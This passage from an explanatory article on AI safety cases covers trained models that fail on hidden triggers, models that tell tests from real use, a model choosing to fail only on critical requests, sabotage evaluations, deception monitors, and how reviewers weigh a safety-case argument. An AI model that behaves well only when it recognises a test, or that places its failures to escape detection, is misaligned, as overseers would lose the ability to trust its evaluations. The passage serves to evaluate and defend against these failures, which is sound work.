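The effect didn't depend on explicit labels. In one variation, the two kinds of prompt were unlabeled ARC-Easy questions and reading-comprehension questions. Training on reading comprehension raised accuracy there from 17.2% to 34.3% and reduced accuracy on ARC-Easy from 36.5% to 0%. Another variation kept the labels but distinguished the policies by the language of their reasoning instead of by a name they gave. The policy for label B reasoned in Chinese. After training on label B, the model also reasoned in Chinese on 95% of label A questions, and its accuracy on them fell from 55% to 11%.

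### Why training selects a policy

Barzdukas and colleagues explain the result with a simplified model. Suppose the language model follows policy i with probability wᵢ, and policy i earns an average reward rᵢ on the training prompts. The overall average reward is the sum of wᵢ × rᵢ. Each probability depends on an adjustable number ηᵢ through wᵢ = exp(ηᵢ)/(sum of all the exponentials). When training changes these numbers in the direction that raises the average reward fastest,

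rate of change of ηᵢ = wᵢ × (rᵢ − average reward)

Suppose Alice and Bob each start with a probability of 0.5, and on label A Alice earns 0.6 while Bob earns 0. The average reward is 0.3, so Alice's η rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. Alice becomes more likely, and the process continues.

The researchers prove that, unless all the rewards are equal, the probability of every policy that earns less than the best one shrinks towards zero. If two policies tie for the best reward, the probability of the one that started out more likely grows relative to the other's. The proof assumes the policies themselves stay fixed, which may not hold in real training.

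The formula contains only rewards on training prompts, so Alice's refusals under label B don't count against her. Neither Alice nor Bob answered under both labels, so there was no well-behaved policy for training to select. Such a policy would have tied with Alice on label A, and the reward would not have favored it over her.

### More labels and later dates

The researchers used six labels, A to F, for different kinds of task. They created 20 policies, each of which answered under a different set of three labels and refused under the other three. After they trained the model on A, D and F, it almost always followed the policy that answered under exactly those three. Its accuracy reached roughly 60% on the trained labels and fell to zero on B, C and E.

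Another version used years as labels. Each of three policies answered questions dated up to its cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused later ones. The model at first followed the 2024 policy 78% of the time. After training on questions labelled 2025, it followed the 2025 policy 81% of the time, and after further training on 2026, it followed the 2026 policy 96% of the time. Accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero. Continued training in deployment could have the same weakness if each update corrects the model only up to the present.

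### Which of these failures a win rate would catch

If answers are judged by correctness and ties count as half a win, the win rate is 50% plus half the difference in accuracy. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma model would win 61.5% of comparisons with its starting checkpoint under label A and 30% under label B. A developer who tested only new questions with label A would see a successful training run and miss the failure that a separate test of label B would reveal immediately.

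The same reasoning applies to the 1,000 out-of-domain prompts in the running example:

| Where the trained model fails | What the test would show |
|---|---|
| On every legal question, where law is half the set | A win rate near zero on 500 prompts |
| On every prompt with a feature that 10 of the prompts share | A fall of at most 1 point in the overall win rate |
| On a feature that none of the prompts has | Nothing |
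| On events that happen after the test | Nothing, because nobody can write those prompts yet |
| Only when the prompt doesn't look like a test | Nothing, if the model recognises every test prompt |

Random sampling often misses rare triggers. If a trigger appears in 1 in 1,000 prompts, a random set of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of not containing it. The developer can instead use the method from the experiments, which is to keep each question the same and change one detail, such as the date, the user's stated job or a notice that the conversation is being monitored. This would reveal a model that answers safely with one date and harmfully with another, but it finds only the triggers that the developer thinks to try.

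Barzdukas and colleagues built their models to fail, so the results show that a model can succeed in training and still behave badly elsewhere, but not how often this happens. They describe the experiments as small and artificial. They changed the labels, the tasks and the way of identifying a policy one at a time, and found it hard to change all of them together. They also don't claim that natural failures work the same way.

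The reward in these experiments was correctness, not a reward model's score. It was accurate on every prompt it scored, and the model still failed on other prompts. A perfectly accurate judge wouldn't have prevented the failure, though it could have revealed it if the test included prompts that triggered it.

### When the model recognises a test

A test with no failures is weaker evidence if the model behaves well only when it recognises a test. Suppose the trained model recognises 900 of the developer's 1,000 prompts as tests and behaves well on those. Only the other 100 provide evidence about its behaviour in use. If none of them produces a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate in use is 3%, rather than the 0.3% calculated from all 1,000, and even that assumes the 100 resemble real prompts. If the model recognises all 1,000, the test gives no bound.

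Collecting more prompts may not help. Kaur notes that if a model infers that it is being tested and adopts one strategy for the whole test, that choice limits how much all its answers together can reveal. Recognising the test can also distort the win rate. If training made the model better at spotting tests, the win rate may compare the trained model's best behaviour with the checkpoint's ordinary behaviour.

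AISI has tried to measure how well models can tell its tests from real use. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether AI research assistants would sabotage safety research. In their simulations, a second language model played the user and supplied the results of the assistant's actions. To make these realistic, the researchers copied the instructions and tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. They then compared three sets of transcripts:

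- Real coding sessions by AISI staff.
- Simulated sessions with the same ordinary tasks.
- Simulated sessions with opportunities for sabotage.

In one check, a model saw two transcripts and had to say which came from a test. In another, it saw one transcript, presented as its own earlier conversation, and had to say whether that conversation had been a test.

When both transcripts involved ordinary tasks, most models did worse than guessing. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But all the models in this check could pick out the sabotage scenarios, often because the tasks were unusually sensitive. Better simulation can't fully solve that problem if such tasks are rare in real use. The researchers didn't run these checks on GPT-5, although they tested it for sabotage.

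They also counted how often models suggested, unprompted, that they might be in a test. With reasoning turned on, the pre-release Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage in any of the four models tested. They caution that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident it won't be caught, or in response to a trigger they didn't try.

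Newer models seem better at telling simulated tests from real use. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) showed models pairs of transcripts, one from a simulated test and one from real use. The table shows how often each model judged the simulated transcript more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would pick the simulated one about half the time.

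| Model | Standard simulation | Refined simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

For the refined version, a copy of the model under test criticised each step of the simulation and chose the most realistic alternative. This made the tests more convincing, but they drifted from their original purpose, especially with GPT-5.5. Differences in task don't fully explain the gap, because the researchers' best single method still reached less than 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 when they recreated tasks from real coding sessions. AISI's near-chance result for older models therefore shouldn't reassure a developer who is testing a newer one.

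A model that can spot a test when asked may not do so unprompted, and may not change its behaviour. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat unprompted remarks as a lower bound on awareness and the paired comparison as probably close to an upper bound. They can't measure unspoken awareness directly.

A developer can run a similar check by mixing the 1,000 test prompts with real user prompts and asking the trained model to identify the tests. If the model succeeds most of the time, the safety case should not present a clean result as a bound on failures in deployment.

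### When the model chooses where to fail

Even a correct bound on the failure rate may not limit the damage. The research agenda of UK AISI's alignment team discusses training methods that guarantee a success rate of 1 − ε, where ε is a small tolerated error rate. It describes a case in which a sufficiently advanced model controls which prompts it fails on, which is worse for safety than the randomly spread errors that standard learning theory assumes.

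Suppose a model handles a million requests, of which 100 are critical, such as approving changes to a security system. The developer tolerates an error rate of 0.1%, or 1,000 errors.

| How the errors fall | Total errors | Errors on critical requests |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1,000 | 0.1 on average |
| Where the model chooses | 100 | 100 |

The model that chooses has an overall error rate of 0.01%, a tenth of what the developer allows, but it fails on every critical request. A random test of 1,000 prompts would probably miss this, because about 90% of such tests would contain no critical request. The failures would lower the overall win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points.

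The developer should therefore test critical requests separately. If the model has no failures on 300 independent critical requests, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1%, which would still allow one failure in the 100 real requests. A model that can tell test requests from real ones could pass all 300 tests and fail on real requests.

The agenda suggests averaging over many outputs in high-stakes uses, so that no single answer decides the outcome. This would limit the effect of isolated errors, but not of an error the model repeats in every output.

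## Writing and reviewing the argument in the safety case

To use the 700 out-of-domain wins in a safety case, the developer has to write down the claim they support, the reasoning that connects the wins to the claim, and the doubts a reviewer might raise. The safety case fragment below is invented. Some published evaluations are similar but use a different opponent. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes a win rate for safety, but people judged the answers and the opponent was o3, an earlier release. In *CompassDPO* (2026), a language model judged whether each answer was safer than the preferred answer in a dataset.

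### A claim about what people prefer

Suppose the 1,000 out-of-domain prompts are again half legal and half medical questions. All the numbers in the fragment are illustrative.

| Part | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | On an equal mix of the legal and medical questions that users sent to the previous release in September, users would prefer the trained model's answer to the starting checkpoint's at least 65% of the time | The three claims below |
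| Prompts | The 1,000 test questions are a fair sample of that population | A record of their source, date, topic and distance from both models' training prompts |
| Wins | The reward model scored the trained model's answer higher on 700 questions | The scores and generation settings, with 450 wins on 500 legal questions and 250 on 500 medical ones; for comparison, 800 wins on 1,000 in-domain prompts |
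| Labels | People's choices on the same answer pairs imply a preference rate of at least 65% | Blind labels on 100 random wins and 100 random losses; 660 wins under an independent judge |

People agreed with the reward model on 87 of the 100 sampled wins, and preferred the trained model on 37 of the 100 sampled losses. The estimated preference rate is therefore 0.70 × 0.87 + 0.30 × 0.37, or 72%. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 66% to 78%, so the main claim uses 65%.

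Each supporting claim also needs an assumption, which safety-case writers call a side-claim. The claim about prompts assumes that the record is accurate, the claim about wins assumes that both models answered under the same conditions, and the claim about labels assumes that the labellers choose as users would. A final side-claim is that the main claim follows if the supporting claims and their assumptions hold.

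The developer should then list the defeaters. Some are reasons to doubt the evidence or the inference, and others, called rebutting defeaters, are evidence that the claim itself is false.

| Defeater | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| In a small pilot, users mostly chose the checkpoint's answers | A larger blind sample from the named population |
| Some test questions are near copies of training prompts | A search for the closest training prompts, and a new count without the copies |
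| The questions came from 50 templates | A confidence interval calculated by template |
| Training made answers longer, and the reward model favours length | Blind labels on wins where the trained model's answer is much longer |
| The independent judge learned from the same preference data | A judge with different data and a different base model |
| The labellers were lawyers and doctors, but the claim is about users | Labels from users, or a claim about specialists |
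| The average hides a weak result on one topic | Labels and preference rates for each topic |

The defeater about averages succeeds. The corrected preference rates calculated earlier were 94% on law, which makes up 2% of expected traffic, and 50% on medicine, which makes up 15%. Weighting the two topics by traffic lowers their average rate from 72% to about 55%. The developer should therefore limit the claim to legal questions and label more legal pairs to estimate the preference rate for that claim.

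### Changing the claim to harm

If the developer kept this evidence but changed the main claim to "harmful answers in deployment stay below 0.1%", none of it would still be sufficient.

| Evidence in the fragment | Why it no longer works | What should replace it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 legal and medical questions | Deployment includes other topics, long conversations and deliberate attacks | A random sample of recent traffic, plus separate attack tests |
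| 700 wins | Both answers to a question could be harmful | A count of the trained model's harmful answers |
| Blind labels of preference | People may prefer a harmful answer | Harm labels that follow a written policy |
| An independent preference judge | It also compares answers | A second harm grader with measured error rates |
| Questions from September | "Stay" covers later months | Monitoring after release, and a rule for withdrawing the model |

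The sample also has to be much larger. Finding no harmful answers on 3,000 prompts would put the 95% upper bound at 0.1%, but a model with a true rate of 0.05% would pass that test only 22% of the time. With 20,000 prompts, the developer could allow up to 12 harmful answers and still keep the bound below 0.1%, and the same model would pass 79% of the time. These figures assume independent prompts and a grader that misses no harmful answers.

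OpenAI has published a method, called deployment simulation, for collecting this kind of evidence. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the last reply and has the new model write a replacement. Automated graders then estimate how often the new replies break a rule. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* checks these estimates by repeating the measurement on real traffic after release. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, OpenAI tested the method on four GPT-5-series models and about 1.3 million conversations.

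OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports a result that looks close to what the harm claim requires, but it covers only one kind of harm. The card estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would not violate OpenAI's harassment policy, which leaves 0.0466%, or 466 violations in a million outputs. If three kinds of harm each occurred at that rate and never overlapped, the total would be 0.14%, above the developer's limit.

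OpenAI expects the rate in real use to be lower than its estimate because the estimate leaves out safeguards outside the model. It also warns that traffic changes over time and that tests can't fully reproduce deployment conditions. It uses these estimates mainly to look for regressions, and they would need further support to serve as an upper bound.

The developer must also correct for the grader's mistakes. OpenAI's automated monitor for deception in GPT-5's reasoning flagged about 2.1% of responses to representative conversations. On a test set, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of deceptive responses. If those figures held in real traffic, the true rate of deception would be 2.1% × 0.81 / 0.84, or about 2.0%. But the share of correct flags usually falls when the behaviour is rarer, so a developer who expects a rate near 0.1% would have to measure that share again.

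Outside reviewers usually can't see a company's traffic. OpenAI has tested a public substitute, WildChat, which is a collection of real chatbot conversations. It regenerated replies to roughly 100,000 of these conversations and compared the rates of 19 kinds of bad behaviour with those in production. OpenAI notes that older public conversations may not reveal the same failures as current traffic. A reviewer who uses WildChat should therefore treat a clean result as weaker evidence than one from the company's own traffic.

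### How confident a reviewer can be

The 65% in the main claim is the rate at which users prefer the trained model. A reviewer also needs to know how likely the claim is to be true. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues approach this with Assurance 2.0, a general method for building and challenging safety cases. They apply it to an argument that an AI system can't cause serious cyber harm.

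The reviewer first checks whether the argument is logically valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are true. The fragment is valid only because its final side-claim states that the other parts establish the main claim. Writing that side-claim down gives the reviewer a specific statement to challenge. The reviewer should also look for words that change meaning, such as "people" meaning doctors in the evidence but users in the claim.

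For the argument to be sound, each piece of evidence must also be strong enough to meet a threshold set in advance. Barrett and colleagues discuss measuring its strength by how much it changes the probability of the claim. Suppose a reviewer was already 90% sure that users would prefer the trained model, because it learned from people's preferences. If the 700 wins raise that to 95%, they add only 5 percentage points.

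The reviewer then looks for defeaters, ideally with help from people outside the company. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a trial, with the developers as the defence and the challengers as the prosecution. A claim with an unresolved defeater counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it.

Some minor doubts will remain, such as whether users will ask different questions next year. Someone has to assess how likely each doubt is to matter and how much harm could result, then decide whether to accept the risk.

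The reviewer can also give each part of the fragment a probability. These values are illustrative:

| Part | Probability that it holds |
|---|---|
| The record shows that the sample is fair | 95% |
| The record is accurate | 90% |
| The scores show 700 wins | 99% |
| Both models answered under the same conditions | 99% |
| The labels imply a rate of at least 65% | 95% |
| The labellers choose as users would | 85% |
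| Together, these parts establish the main claim | 95% |

If the parts are independent, multiplying the probabilities gives an overall confidence of 64%. A more cautious method adds up the doubts, which are 5%, 10%, 1%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 5%. They total 42%, so the overall confidence is at least 58%, whether or not the parts are independent.

Barrett and colleagues found that a fragment with seven parts needs about 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall. They doubt that developers could achieve this for parts that depend on predictions. They also cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 viewed such calculations negatively and one viewed them positively.

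The calculation can also give a higher figure for a worse safety case. If the developer deleted the side-claim about labellers, the product would rise from 64% to 76%, although the evidence would be no better.

The numbers are more useful for deciding what to do next. If better labelling raised confidence in the labellers from 85% to 95%, overall confidence would rise from 64% to 72%. Complete certainty about the win count and test conditions would raise it only to 66%. The developer should therefore spend the next week improving the labels rather than measuring the win rate more precisely.

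The same reasoning shows how much a second judge adds. By Bayes' rule, its result multiplies the probability of the claim by

P(result if the claim is true) / P(result overall)

where both probabilities take the existing evidence into account. Suppose the claim has a probability of 60% before the second judge's result. The table shows the effect of a second judge that also favours the trained model.

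| Second judge | Chance it favours the trained model if the claim is true | Chance if the claim is false | New probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the same preference data | 95% | 90% | 61% |
| Trained on different data | 90% | 30% | 82% |

The judge trained on the same data adds almost nothing, because it would probably have favoured the trained model anyway.

### Which defeaters to investigate first

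Barrett and colleagues recommend starting with defeaters that could break the argument's logic, followed by those that would require the largest changes to the argument or the system. For the rest, they calculate a priority score:

priority = (probability that the defeater is right + gain in confidence if it is wrong) / effort

Each quantity runs from 0 to 1, and the developer can give them different weights. Here are three defeaters from the developer's list, with equal weights and illustrative values:

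| Defeater | Probability | Gain | Effort | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions are near copies of training prompts | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| Labellers choose differently from users | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| The models had different length limits | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The developer should search for copies first because the search is quick, even though the doubt about labellers is more serious. The gains are much smaller than the probabilities, so they barely affect the ranking. Barrett and colleagues advise testing other weights, and in this example, giving the gain ten times as much weight leaves the order unchanged.

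The probabilities are still guesses. To make such guesses more repeatable, Barrett and colleagues had 50 simulated experts, all copies of the older model GPT-4o-mini, revise their estimates over several rounds. On 100 test questions, the simulated experts' forecasts were better calibrated than those of a human forecasting site, although copies of one model can make the same mistakes.

### What established safety practice would add

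The fragment begins with a measurement the developer already had, but in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan argue that a safety case should begin with hazards, meaning possible sources of harm, and cover the system from design to retirement. They criticise frontier AI safety cases for relying too much on tests before release. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and that bird-strike tests are only one step.

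They also object to claims that rest on evidence without an argument. One of their examples is the claim in a published template that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Barrett and colleagues expanded that part of the same template into smaller claims with explicit assumptions, which partly answers the objection. The developer's fragment does this too, but it still identifies no hazard. An entry in a hazard log, the record that safety engineers keep of each hazard, might read:

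- **Hazard:** The model gives confident advice about drug doses.
- **Hazardous event:** A user follows advice that contains a dangerous dose.
- **Development:** Doctors label answers about doses, and the developer corrects training data that rewards leaving out warnings.
- **Before release:** Doctors check the trained model's answers to a separate set of questions about doses.
- **After release:** Staff monitor real answers, and a named manager can withdraw the feature.
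- **Remaining risk:** The manager records why further reductions would cost far more than they would achieve, and accepts what is left.

The 700 wins are not direct evidence for this entry. A drop in the win rate on medical questions could prompt the doctors to check again, but a high win rate would not show that the doses were safe.

Without this work, a safety case can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that approves a decision without making the system safer. The developer's fragment runs that risk if it was written only after the release decision.

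Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that many quantitative methods from other industries may not work for AI, and that developers have no agreed list of hazards. Their worked example covers only two hazardous events, deceptive alignment and help with weapons of mass destruction. The developer can still adopt the basic process of identifying hazards, reducing them and assigning responsibility for what remains.

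### Whether to include the win rate

The best reason to include win rates is that they detect regressions with little human effort once the developer has tested the judge. The developer can score 1,000 new pairs and repeat the comparison after every update. If the win rate on the 500 medical questions fell from 50% to 42%, the drop would exceed its margin of error of about 6 points. The developer would then have a reason to pause and ask doctors to read the answers, even without knowing whether the model or the judge had changed.

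A safety case could use the win rate to support the narrow claim that the developer's process would detect a large drop in quality on the tested prompts. The developer can test this claim by making a copy of the model worse on purpose and checking whether the win rate falls.

The main argument against including win rates is that a precise number can inspire more confidence than the evidence justifies. The 70% win rate has a margin of error of 2.8 points, but the illustrative confidence in the whole argument is only 64%. A busy executive may remember the 70% and forget the assumptions behind it.

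Twenty-five specialists in defence, intelligence and law enforcement tried to get GPT-5 and o3 to help plan violent attacks. With the models' names hidden, they judged GPT-5's responses safer 65.1% of the time (OpenAI gives a 95% interval of 63.7% to 66.5%). About 4,500 independent comparisons would produce an interval that narrow. A reviewer should ask whether the interval accounts for differences among the 25 specialists.

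OpenAI also attributes the result partly to how much detail the models gave. Less detail can make an answer safer, but the win rate doesn't show how often GPT-5 still gave useful help with an attack.

The developer should include the win rate only alongside the corrected preference rate and the main unresolved doubts. The summary should also state the unfavourable side of the result. Barrett and colleagues recommend this kind of negative framing because positive framing can encourage people to take risks. In the fragment, the summary would tell executives that users would prefer the old answer on about 28% of questions in the tested mix, and on about half of the medical ones.

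### A reviewer's checklist

Each failed check should change the safety case. A reviewer can drop a claim, narrow it to what the evidence supports, or ask the developer to measure again.

| Check | If it fails |
|---|---|
| The claim is about preference or regressions, not the rate of harm | **Drop** the win rate as support, and ask for harm labels |
| The claim names the prompts, the people, the opponent and the rate | **Narrow** it to what the developer tested |
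| Both models had the same settings, and the checkpoint wins about half of comparisons with itself | **Re-measure** after fixing the procedure |
| The test prompts contain no near copies of either model's training prompts | **Re-measure** without the copies |
| Each prompt set supports the claim separately | **Narrow** the claim to the sets that do |
| People labelled a random, blind sample of these two models' answers | **Re-measure** with new labels |
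| The whole interval for the corrected rate lies above the stated rate | **Narrow** the claim by lowering the rate |
| An independent judge also favours the trained model | **Re-measure** by labelling the disputed pairs, and **drop** the claim if people side with the independent judge |
| Outside challengers have looked for defeaters, and the developer has answered each one or recorded who accepts the risk | **Drop** the claim until this is done |
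| The developer will repeat the test after each update | **Narrow** the claim to the tested version |
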